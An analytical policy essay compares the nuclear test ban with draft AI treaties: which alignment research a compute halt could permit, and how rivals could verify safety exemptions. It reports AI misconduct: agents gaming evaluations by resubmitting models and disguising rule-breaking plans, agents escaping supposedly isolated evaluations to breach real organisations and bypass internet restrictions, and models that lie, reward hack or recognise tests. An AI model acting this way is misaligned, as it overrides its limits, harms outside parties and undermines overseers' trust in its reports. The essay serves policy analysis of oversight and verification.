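| Subject | Scher and colleagues | Sister draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods for general AI | Methods that "significantly" raise capability towards superintelligence or "dramatically" cut the compute it needs | Any improvement to frontier methods that makes AI more capable or more efficient |
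| Training spread across many sites | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored sites or evade the compute limits | All such methods, and any for widely available hardware |
| AI other than machine learning | Research that would materially advance towards superintelligence | All research |
| AI chips | Better manufacturing and better designs | The same |

The argument for such a line is that a compute limit will not last without one. But the adverbs in its wording are open to dispute. If a researcher makes training 20 percent more efficient, the sister draft restricts the work, but under the other draft the researcher can fairly say that the improvement isn't dramatic. Six such improvements would make training about three times as efficient (1.2⁶ ≈ 3), which equals a year of efficiency gains at the historical rate. A state could let its scientists publish six such papers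 a year and lose the protection that the restriction was supposed to give.

A line based on the purpose of research could also let through work that advances general capabilities. Scher and colleagues permit and encourage research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, that does not advance general capabilities. But a team that only wants to read X-rays faster might discover a training method that also works for many other tasks. Their draft would require each government to set up a secure way to report and contain such accidental discoveries. The team would have broken no rule by starting the work, but it would have to keep the result confidential.

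No list could foresee every case, so the technical body could also reinterpret and change the categories. Since 1946, American law has treated information on certain nuclear subjects as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and officials similarly have to decide every day which information falls under those subjects. One government runs that system, but under an AI treaty American and Chinese officials would have to agree on how to classify a new algorithm, possibly one that only one country's companies knew how to use.

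Scher and colleagues propose a more precise rule for larger projects, under which any training run above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors would check techniques against the list instead of judging the researcher's aims. They would still need to recognise an unapproved technique in someone else's code, and the list would not restrict research on small models.

### Two treaties that permit by purpose

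The nuclear test ban prohibits explosions whatever their purpose. Negotiators on biological and chemical weapons could not use a rule like that, because the materials for a weapon are often the same ones that doctors and manufacturers use. Their treaties are closer models for restricted AI research than the test ban is.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It sets no numerical limits and has no inspectorate. A state may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but the same culture is illegal if the state wants it for a weapon.

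Later disputes have therefore been about intentions that outsiders could not inspect. In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a weapons plant, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat for more than a decade, until President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. By then the Soviet Union had run an illegal programme for two decades, with tens of thousands of staff. The wording can cast doubt on defensive work too. When newspapers revealed in 2001 that the United States had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, American officials replied that the project was lawful because it was for defence, which foreign governments had no means of confirming.

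The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also permits chemicals according to their purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". But it adds lists of chemicals, site declarations and inspections. For the most dangerous listed chemicals, such as nerve agents, a state may keep no more than one tonne in total for research, medicine and protection. It must also declare any facility that makes more than small laboratory amounts of them.

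These additions have not prevented cheating, but they have given accusers something to check. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stocks. Inspectors compared the declaration with samples and records, found discrepancies and kept asking about them for years. In 2021 the other members suspended Syria's voting rights. The purpose rule covered a weapon that the lists had missed. The Novichok nerve agent used in a 2018 attack in the English city of Salisbury was not on any list, but using it as a weapon was still illegal. The members added such agents to the list the following year. Russia, which Britain blamed, denied involvement, and the convention did not settle who was responsible.

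The AI drafts resemble the chemical convention more than the test ban. They combine a broad prohibition with declared sites, approved techniques and a quantity limit, and these limits would give inspectors something more definite to check than a laboratory's intentions. However, 10²⁴ FLOP can train a more capable system every year, whereas a tonne of nerve agent is as deadly now as it was in 1993. The first premise could hold for AI initially, because two governments can agree on a compute limit and measure against it, but they would have to keep agreeing on new limits for it to remain true.

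## Which AI safety research would be permitted

Stockpile stewardship keeps old warhead designs working. Its engineers know what a warhead should do because the United States once exploded others like it, and they succeed if the warheads would still perform that way. Much AI safety research, by contrast, is meant to find out how to build systems more capable than today's without losing control of them. If alignment researchers succeed, companies will build those systems.

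This difference makes two of the argument's premises harder to defend. The first is that permitted work is enough to achieve safety, which is harder for a system nobody has built than for one that already works. The second is that permitted work doesn't provide the advantage that the agreement is meant to prevent, but a reliable method of aligning superintelligence would remove the best reason for not building it. The nearest nuclear equivalent is research into new and more powerful warheads, which laboratories may design under the test ban but can't certify with much confidence.

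### Maintaining existing models and preparing for new ones

Some AI safety work resembles stewardship. If governments capped training, people would go on using the models they already had, and those models have faults. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty would allow this use, point out that users can fairly easily "jailbreak" a model, meaning that they phrase a request to get around its developer's restrictions. Current models also lie to users and "reward hack", meaning that they find unintended ways to score well on a task. Engineers who correct such faults are doing something like replacing a worn part in a warhead, except that the faults were there from the start.

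Safety work for future models is harder to compare with stewardship. Scher and colleagues expect much tougher alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure. Researchers can develop a method on today's models, but they can only predict whether it will work on such a system. Weapon scientists also rely on predictions, but they can check their simulation codes against data from more than a thousand past explosions. AI researchers have no such data on superintelligent systems and could not collect any without building the systems that the agreement forbids.

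A rule that permitted only maintenance would be hard to apply, because the same experiment often serves both to maintain current models and to develop new ones. A team that stops a current model from lying has corrected a fault, but it may also have removed an obstacle to building the model's successor.

### Sorting the hard cases

Negotiators could classify safety research by how much training compute it takes, whether it needs a frontier model (one of the most capable available), and how much it would help a project raise AI capabilities, regardless of the researchers' purposes. The table rates five kinds of safety research on these criteria. The ratings are rough judgements, and nobody has negotiated such a classification.

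| Safety research | Training compute | Need for a frontier model | Use to a capability project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability on a fixed model | Little or none | Moderate, since large models may work differently from small ones | Low to moderate |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | None, unless testers retrain the model | High | Moderate, since it shows where a model is weak |
| Small models trained to misbehave | Little | Low | Low |
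| Safety training by reinforcement learning | Little to very large | High for faults that only strong models have | High |
| Alignment research by AI agents | Little per experiment, but the agents take computing power to run | High for the agents, lower for the models they train | Very high |

Interpretability research is closest to taking a warhead apart for inspection. Researchers record a model's internal activity as it runs and try to explain it, without changing the model's parameters. They may train a small separate network to help interpret the recordings, but this takes little computing power. Their findings might lead to a better design for the next model, though only indirectly.

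Researchers also train small models to deceive or to pursue a hidden goal, then check whether their methods can detect or remove the behaviour. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Retraining a model of 7 billion parameters on 100 million tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. That is less than a two-thousandth of the 10²² operations at which monitoring begins in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Like tests that implode tantalum instead of plutonium, these experiments use a substitute that may not behave like the real thing.

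In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Developers can use the same code and chips to reward honest answers or working software. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came out of alignment research, and it turned hard-to-control language models into the useful assistants that companies now sell. An inspector could ask to see the scoring rule, but it might not separate safety training from capability training, because rewarding a model for finishing long tasks honestly also trains it to finish long tasks.

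A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model could do something dangerous, such as break into computer systems. It does not change the model, and it is useful only if the testers have access to the model they are worried about. A company can also use the results to choose which skills to train next. The greater difficulty is that the test itself can do harm, as several companies found in 2026.

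### Alignment research by AI agents

The hardest case is research that AI agents carry out themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well agents can do such research. The team, from Anthropic, its fellowship programme and UC Berkeley, built automated researchers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 model. The agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models, one fault at a time. The faults included deception, giving in to jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user at the expense of the truth).

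For each fault, four agents surveyed the published literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one H200 chip and sent the trained model to a separate evaluator. The agents could read one another's results. They were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or use test data, and a monitoring model checked their code for both.

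The evaluator measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score each method closed:

fraction closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator took the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, so a method that raised the model's scores on most of them but left one unchanged scored zero. It also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

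For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the team selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

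Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison was unfair, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But the agents cost only about $4 an hour each. Five of them working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, compared with $1,200 for one human researcher working eight hours.

These results support the premise that permitted work can be enough, at least for known faults. An H200 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so half an hour of training takes at most 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Half-hour runs for all 1,601 methods the team examined would total less than 3 × 10²¹ operations, below the draft's monitoring threshold for a single run. The agents needed a frontier model, but they only ran it, which the draft does not count as training.

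The team then gave Claude Sonnet 5 a task closer to a company's real problem, which was to improve an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained only about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65 percent on an automated audit of its behaviour, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. The early version had already had some alignment-related training, so the examples don't account for the whole score. But training on them took little compute. If the model had a trillion parameters and each example ran to 1,000 tokens, one pass through the data would take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations.

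The experiment does much less to support the premise that permitted work does not help with forbidden work. A laboratory could replace the safety benchmarks with tests of programming or scientific reasoning and leave the rest of the system almost unchanged. The draft would restrict that work, but the laboratory would already have the agents and know how to use them. In training a stronger model, Sonnet 5 was also doing a small part of the work of AI developing its own successors, which *Superintelligence Strategy* says states should deter. India objected in 1996 that a test ban would simply move weapons development into the best laboratories, and a rival could make the same objection to an AI agreement that exempted automated alignment research.

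The study also covers only faults that somebody can already measure. Chen and colleagues warn that new or rare faults have no benchmark for agents to improve on, and that some faults may appear only when a model works for days. If each of 150 trials took three days, five agents working in parallel would need 90 days. They say alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, for which feedback is easier to get.

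The team also found agents cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. Some made training data that imitated the benchmark, and some disguised plans that broke the rules. None of the methods the team reported came from these attempts, but the team says its agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a danger that would remain even if every agent were honest. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people align the next. Much of the research would produce results that are hard to check, so people and agents could overlook the same errors. The safety assessment would look convincing, and the developers would go ahead with a system that was not aligned.

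### Whether safety work needs the strongest models

If researchers can only learn to control advanced systems by studying them, an agreement that bans such systems also bans the necessary safety work. A critic of pausing argued this in 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, on the grounds that engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time and improve it by seeing how it fails. A pause would leave researchers testing ideas on models no stronger than GPT-4, which the critic thought already behaved well.

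As evidence, the critic cited the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Alignment researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. The critic thought this work achieved little and spread misleading ideas. The critic preferred gradual progress, in which each new system is only a little stronger than the last and developers use well-tested models to help align it.

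The general argument is still strong, but the example is out of date. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets people keep using existing models, so an agreement reached now would leave researchers with models far more capable than GPT-4 and would not return them to the conditions of 2019. It is unclear how long they could keep learning from those models.

Scher and colleagues doubt that frontier access is worth the danger. They reject the argument that AI could do alignment research quickly enough for a short pause to suffice. The first systems with general human-level ability might not be able to solve alignment, and stronger ones would have a better chance but would be more dangerous to create. Developers would also need those systems to be aligned already, or would have to get useful work out of unaligned ones. Scher and colleagues think each is unlikely, and that developers would struggle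 to be justifiably confident in either. They call relying on such a plan "an irresponsible gamble" and would prepare for a halt that might last decades.

Some readers who commented on the draft online accepted that a long halt might be necessary but objected to its effect on research. One argued that alignment research needs money, talented people, computing power and capable models as well as time, with the models serving as both assistants and subjects of experiments. This commenter wanted researchers to work on the most capable models they could study at minimal risk, and to identify those models by testing whether people can keep them under control.

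Another reader thought the problem was administrative. If a government's safety team could not continue without a large experiment, it could apply to the international body, and a panel of independent researchers would check whether more computing was the only solution. If it was, the body could build a data centre for that team. A third reader replied that an agreement would take at least a year and more likely three, and by then AI would already have reached the limit of what was safe. This reader thought existing models could still do much more to help researchers, but models able to do whole research projects alone would be unacceptably dangerous in large numbers.

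Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, takes a position between these in a 2026 essay, the tenth in his series on solving the alignment problem. He supports restraint, mainly to buy time for alignment research on real AI systems, including automated research. He argues that human researchers are too few and too slow, so an agreement would have to give automated researchers enough computing power and access to sufficiently capable models.

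One practical reason Carlsmith gives for not waiting decades is that a secret project could catch up with a paused leader. By one estimate he cites, the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 halvings to catch up, or about 27 months. With a hundredth, it would need about 53 months. Carlsmith thinks progress would probably slow during a pause, but he expects a few years of restraint to be easier to sustain than a few decades. He therefore wants an agreement that sets safety standards for each stage of AI development and offers a realistic prospect of meeting them.

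Carlsmith also gives a way to judge whether permitted research is productive enough to justify waiting. During the wait, other catastrophes could happen that safe superintelligence might have prevented. If the annual risk of such a catastrophe is 0.1 percent, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as safety research lowers the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. If the measure is instead a living person's chance of dying that year, which he puts at 0.75 percent, research has to lower the risk by nearly one percentage point. He thinks this is easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades. If an agreement restricted safety research so tightly that the risk stopped falling, the same calculation would count against continuing the halt.

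One alternative is to use a period of restraint to make people more intelligent and leave alignment to them. Carlsmith attributes this plan to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would avoid most of the dispute over frontier models, but Carlsmith expects biological methods of raising intelligence to take more than a decade, longer than he thinks most restraint would last.

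Others doubt that any research plan would survive a pause. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 forum post, reports a casual conversation with a contributor to the group Anima Labs, who called working out a safe transition during a pause "a pipe dream". The contributor argued that governments would find it almost impossible politically to end the pause, and that secret AI projects are unusually tempting because AI is useful even when kept secret. A state that secretly improves its warheads gets little everyday benefit from them. This is one person's informal opinion, but the comparison with weapons is reasonable.

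Good evidence supports the premise that permitted work is enough for known faults in existing models. For systems well beyond today's, the premise depends on whether methods developed on weaker models continue to work, and nobody has shown that they will. Access to frontier models would give researchers better evidence but also bring them closer to the systems the agreement is meant to prevent.

### What the drafts would exempt

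The test ban makes no exception for safety work, whereas the AI drafts would ban large training runs but let officials approve exceptions for particular purposes. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let its technical body exempt "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the body's director considers safe. An exception could permit a supervised run above the 10²⁴ limit, or create a presumption that smaller monitored runs will be approved.

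The United States and China could each veto such an exception. The sister draft would instead require a two-thirds majority of its executive council. On a council of two, both members would have to agree, so each would still have a veto. On a council of six, four members could approve a safety evaluation over the other two's objections. A larger council would make it harder for one government to block useful safety work, but a large power might not join an agreement that let others approve a project it feared.

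Both lists name safety evaluations but not alignment research. Scher and colleagues also protect research on specific applications, but alignment research on general-purpose models fits poorly in that category. If a new safety method also made training much more efficient, the technical body could monitor or ban the work.

Even a method that improved only safety could be restricted, because a new technique would not yet be on the approved list for monitored runs. A team could test it freely on small models but would need approval for a larger trial. The experiments by Chen and colleagues are so small that they would mostly avoid this restriction. Reinforcement learning on a frontier model over long tasks might not avoid it, and further training above 10²³ operations would be illegal without an exception.

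The technical body would do some safety work itself. It could test models trained within the limits, using its own facilities or monitored data centres, to check whether the limits still made sense. This testing would not give governments access to one another's models. Its purpose would be to maintain the halt, and it would not by itself produce a way to align stronger systems.

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers have "a years-long track record" of solving problems, but the draft never plainly says that researchers may do the work needed to build that record. The technical body could permit this work through its power to make exceptions, but officials afraid of approving a disaster would have good reason to refuse. A negotiated treaty would do better to name alignment research as permitted and state the conditions for it.

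### What companies stopped in 2026

In 2026 the leading companies had to make such decisions about their own work. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR, which tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack, and concluded that they seemed to be mainly seeking information about how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

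The harm in these cases came from safety research that most people would be quickest to permit. A company tests a model's hacking ability to learn whether the model is dangerous, and a realistic test requires letting it try to hack. Similarly, some weapon safety tests in the 1950s produced an unexpected nuclear yield while designers were checking that a device could not explode by accident.

Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning aimed at deployment. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

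OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access. It stopped that run and said it would pause other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. (Inference means running a trained model.) The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

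These pauses did not stop a good deal of work. Anthropic's pause applied to the environments it considered riskier, so others could presumably continue. The wording of OpenAI's August pause left room for training not meant for deployment, and its September pause did not cover weaker models or work without tools. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted its largest run.

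Both companies stopped activities that they thought might cause harm outside the laboratory, including evaluations, instead of simply stopping capability work and exempting safety work. The pauses resemble the test ban more closely than the draft treaties do, because a safety purpose did not excuse a dangerous experiment. The difference is that physicists can calculate whether an experiment will stay subcritical, while the companies had believed that their agents were isolated.

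The incidents support both sides of the dispute over frontier models. Researchers could hardly have discovered this behaviour by studying GPT-4, which was much less able to carry out long tasks without help. But they discovered it through break-ins at real organisations, the kind of experiment that Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

Halting evaluations also hinders safety work. OpenAI needed confidence in new safeguards before it could resume, and the most convincing test of a safeguard is to run a capable agent under it. A laboratory could start with weaker models and fewer tools and increase both gradually, much as Los Alamos began its 1960 experiments with too little nuclear material for a chain reaction. An exemption for evaluations could require this gradual approach, along with proof that the test environment has no working connection to outside systems. The laboratory would still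 have to decide when to try the strongest model, and it would have no measurement like criticality to show that the next step was too large.

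## Whether rivals could trust a safety research exemption

A government that exempts safety research from an AI agreement has to convince its rivals that the work really is safety research, and the fourth premise requires that they be able to tell. From outside, rivals can see how large an AI project is but not what it is for. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips needs roughly 100 megawatts of electricity or more, so satellites can pick out the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. The images don't show whether the chips are training a model to be honest, training it to write software or answering customers' questions.

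A rival may not see small projects. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these methods on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or with around 10²¹ operations in total. Eight H100s running at half speed could perform that many operations in about three days, using about as much power as an electric shower. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not monitor a cluster this small, and Scher knows of no way to reliably find every one.

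However, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and some of the most important innovations help more at some scales than at others. A team that wants to know whether its method improves a frontier model will eventually need far more chips, which are harder to hide. Nobody outside the companies knows how much frontier research depends on such large experiments.

A cheating state might therefore develop a method on a few hidden chips and then look for a large cluster to test it on. A cluster it had already declared for safety research would be convenient.

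### Checking a declared project

Scher lists 28 ways to detect or discourage forbidden research, six of which matter most for a declared safety project. Suppose, for example, that an American laboratory declares 10,000 chips for training a frontier model not to deceive its users, and that the inspectors include Chinese officials.

Before starting, the laboratory would register a research plan describing the purpose, methods and computing needs of each experiment, and the inspectors would decide whether any of the work was forbidden. If the team then did something else, it could hardly call this a misunderstanding. But the inspectors would also see promising ideas before anyone had tried them, and they would have to predict where the research might lead, which the researchers themselves often can't do. Registration would mainly keep honest teams from doing forbidden work by accident, since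 a dishonest team could register a plausible plan and ignore it.

Once the team began writing code, an AI system could screen the code, experiment logs and research documents. It could report only findings that bear on compliance, such as a new training algorithm, so the inspectors would not need to see the code. This would expose few secrets if both governments trusted the system, but they would have to agree on who supplies it. The Americans might fear that a Chinese system would copy their methods, and the Chinese might fear that an American one would overlook violations. Programmers might also trick the system or keep the important code away from it.

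Auditors who worked at the laboratory full-time would make this harder. The American nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. *Article IX* of the sister draft suggests placing auditors in projects that are "difficult to distinguish from Restricted Research", which describes much alignment work. Auditors could attend meetings and talk to staff, and so learn more about a project's purpose than any instrument could show. They would also learn the laboratory's training methods, its models' weaknesses and its security arrangements, and some of them would come from a rival country, whereas inspectors at American power plants work for the American government. A handful of auditors might also struggle to keep up with hundreds of researchers and thousands of AI agents.

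Inspectors may be able to distinguish training from running a finished model by measuring the chips' power use and memory traffic, which disclose little else. These measurements would not distinguish honesty training from capability training, because the two may differ only in the scoring rule. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to review the training code and perhaps the data, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. If AI agents did the research, inspectors would also need to screen what the agents read and wrote, and a user could disguise forbidden work as something else.

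A review of the training code would be most useful against a team that had developed a forbidden method elsewhere and wanted to test it on the declared cluster. It could not stop a state with a hidden cluster large enough to both develop and test the method.

After training, outside testers could look for capability gains that the declared work did not explain. If a project declared as honesty research produced a model that was much better at programming, they would have reason to ask why. They would also learn the model's abilities and weaknesses. But nobody can reliably predict how capable a model will become after a given amount of training, and models increasingly recognise tests, so their scores may mislead. Scher therefore treats an unexplained gain only as a reason to investigate. Testers could not examine a model that the laboratory kept secret.

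The sixth method, whistleblowing, does not depend on what the laboratory declares. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective means of finding secret projects. An insider could reveal that the honesty project was a cover, but might also reveal legitimate secrets or make a false accusation. To encourage reports, governments could offer whistleblowers money, or asylum for them and their families. The American financial regulator pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010.

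Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a large secret project than a small one. If each person on a project has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 300 people does so is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. A government could lower both figures by picking loyal staff. If AI agents replaced most of the researchers, there would be far fewer potential whistleblowers.

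For now, the number of people to watch is manageable. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers could help advance frontier AI. According to a note to *Article IX*, David Luan, who ran an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a giant computing budget. Inspectors could interview these researchers and notice if several left their jobs at once. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, a state will need only chips for a secret project, which is why Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem.

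A treaty could let inspectors search a suspected site at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows this at any facility in a member state, and the host has no right to refuse, but no member has ever requested such an inspection.

### When a rival has to decide without inspectors

Under deterrence, there may be no inspectors. Suppose a state says its cluster of 100,000 H100s is for safety research, and its rival cannot check. The rival can leave the cluster alone and risk an intelligence recursion, or sabotage it and risk retaliation, perhaps war, over research that really was for safety.

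Let L be the cost of wrongly tolerating the project, W the cost of wrongly sabotaging it, and p the chance that the safety label is false. Each cost is measured against what the right choice would have cost. Sabotage then has the lower expected cost when

pL > (1 − p)W, or p > W/(W + L).

If L is 49 times W, the rival should attack once it thinks the chance of deception is more than 2 percent. Intelligence services are seldom 98 percent sure of a foreign government's intentions.

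This assumes that the rival must decide immediately. If it can keep watching and still attack later, tolerating the project is less dangerous. Let q be the chance that it would notice or act too late. The expected loss from tolerance falls to pqL, so the rival should attack only if p exceeds W/(W + qL). The table keeps L at 49 times W.

| Chance of acting too late (q) | Chance of deception above which the rival should attack |
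|---|---|
| 100 percent | 2 percent |
| 50 percent | 4 percent |
| 10 percent | 17 percent |
| 1 percent | 67 percent |

A long breakout time makes q smaller. Suppose the rival would need two months to notice a change in the cluster's work and another month to mount an attack. It would have enough time if breakout took eight months, but not if it took 23 days. Both are possible for a cluster of this size, so the rival can't tell which row of the table applies.

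The exemption also shortens the breakout time, because the state already has a large cluster. A state without one would first have to build it, where satellites could see it. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale one is 12 months.

Inspections could reduce the rival's suspicion. Suppose that it starts with a 20 percent estimate of deception, and that inspectors would clear 90 percent of honest projects and mistakenly clear 30 percent of dishonest ones. If the project passes, the estimate falls to

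(0.2 × 0.3)/(0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 8 percent.

If q, the chance that the rival would act too late, is 10 percent, a passed inspection changes the rival's best choice from attack to tolerance. If the rival would certainly act too late, it should still attack after the project passes. The inspectors would also fail one honest project in ten, and after a failed inspection the rival would put the chance of deception at 64 percent.

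These numbers are invented, and governments don't make such decisions with a formula. A government that doubts AI can give anyone decisive power would put L much lower and have less reason to attack. But a rival may want to sabotage even a project it believes is honest. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a rival in China's position might hope to catch up by delaying the project long enough.

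The test ban can tolerate more doubt than an AI agreement because a missed violation would do less harm than a mistaken attack, which is the reverse of the AI case. A state that misses a rival's hydronuclear experiment loses little, since a kilogram of yield contributes little to a new weapon and the rival would need years to deploy one. An attack on a test site could start a nuclear war. If the loss from missed cheating (L) is a hundredth of the loss from a mistaken attack (W), attacking makes sense only if the chance of cheating is above 99 percent. The United States says it has concluded that Russia conducts forbidden tests, and it has responded by threatening tests of its own. It has years to argue about the evidence, while a state that suspects an intelligence recursion may have only weeks.

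### What could build trust

Rivals could do some of the safety research together. If Chinese and American researchers worked on the same cluster, each government would know much more about how the cluster was being used. If they also shared the results, a government that sabotaged the cluster would be destroying research it expected to use.

Rivals could also share control of the chips. Finke describes proposals in which the parties hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can stop AI development by withholding its key. On a joint safety cluster, a worried government could stop a training run this way without sabotage, and it would be less likely to act too late. Finke doesn't assume that such a system will exist. If it did, a government might also withhold its key to halt honest research during an unrelated dispute.

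After the Soviet collapse, the International Science and Technology Center paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. *Article IX* traces the centre to a 1991 American programme for securing and dismantling weapons in the former Soviet states. A similar centre could hire AI researchers whose capability work had become illegal, giving them less reason to join a secret project.

Governments could most easily share safety research that reveals little a rival could use. Two governments could, for example, study the inner workings of a model that anyone can download, or compare ways of testing for deception. Alignment research by AI agents is more likely to alarm a rival, but a leading state would be least willing to share it, because the rival could use the same agents to improve its own models. Joint work would also not show either country what the other was doing elsewhere.

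Reciprocal visits would be easier to arrange but would show less. Visitors to a data centre could count the chips, which would help their government estimate the breakout time. But they couldn't tell from the racks and cables what had happened there the week before, just as they couldn't from a tour of the Nevada tunnels. To learn more, they would need access to the computing records or instruments of their own.

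In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies let third-party evaluators work inside them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. These evaluators could do much of what Scher wants from resident auditors, such as checking that a project described as safety research was not mainly raising capabilities.

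Chinese officials would have little reason to rely on American companies' voluntary pledges to admit outside evaluators, because each company would choose its own evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement. But the companies and evaluators will have to work out how much an outsider must see to judge a project, and how to stop secrets from leaking. Treaty inspectors would face the same problems with less goodwill on either side, so this experience could help them. If Chinese companies made a similar pledge, the two groups of evaluators could begin by comparing methods.

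### The US–China dialogue and the sceptics

The United States and China have started to discuss AI risks, but neither has publicly proposed inspecting the other's laboratories. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it. During President Xi's state visit that month, the two governments agreed to meet again in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Xinhua announced in *Urgent* (2026).

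On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the part of the dialogue closest to safety research. If governments agreed on how to test for a dangerous capability, they could interpret each other's results more easily, but exchanging methods does not give either side access to the other's models.

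Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. According to the Chinese account, the two countries would cooperate more on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither side has explained how anyone would monitor their spoken agreement to keep people involved in military decisions. United Daily News reported that the next AI dialogue was set for 27 November, but in early December public reports still did not make clear whether it had taken place.

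If an American hacking evaluation escaped into a Chinese network, a prompt warning through the incident channel might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country would be one likely reason to use the channel. He said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. The channel would not help either government find out what a declared cluster was doing.

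Some doubt that the two countries will go much further. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whose remarks VOA also reported, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most that relations allow. He says cooperation is harder because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Bessent has called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

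Recent events support McGuire. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips Chinese companies rent abroad. Beijing called this "economic coercion", according to India TV News' *China hits back at US over warning to American firms*. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but neither seems close to letting the other's auditors into his country's best laboratories.

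Better relations would not remove the sceptics' technical objections. Small experiments would still escape notice, and AI agents would still reduce the number of people who could report a secret project. Monitoring would also have drawbacks. *Article IX* suggests that inspectors track the employment and whereabouts of researchers who used to work on restricted topics or now work on related ones. Scher warns that governments could use such powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

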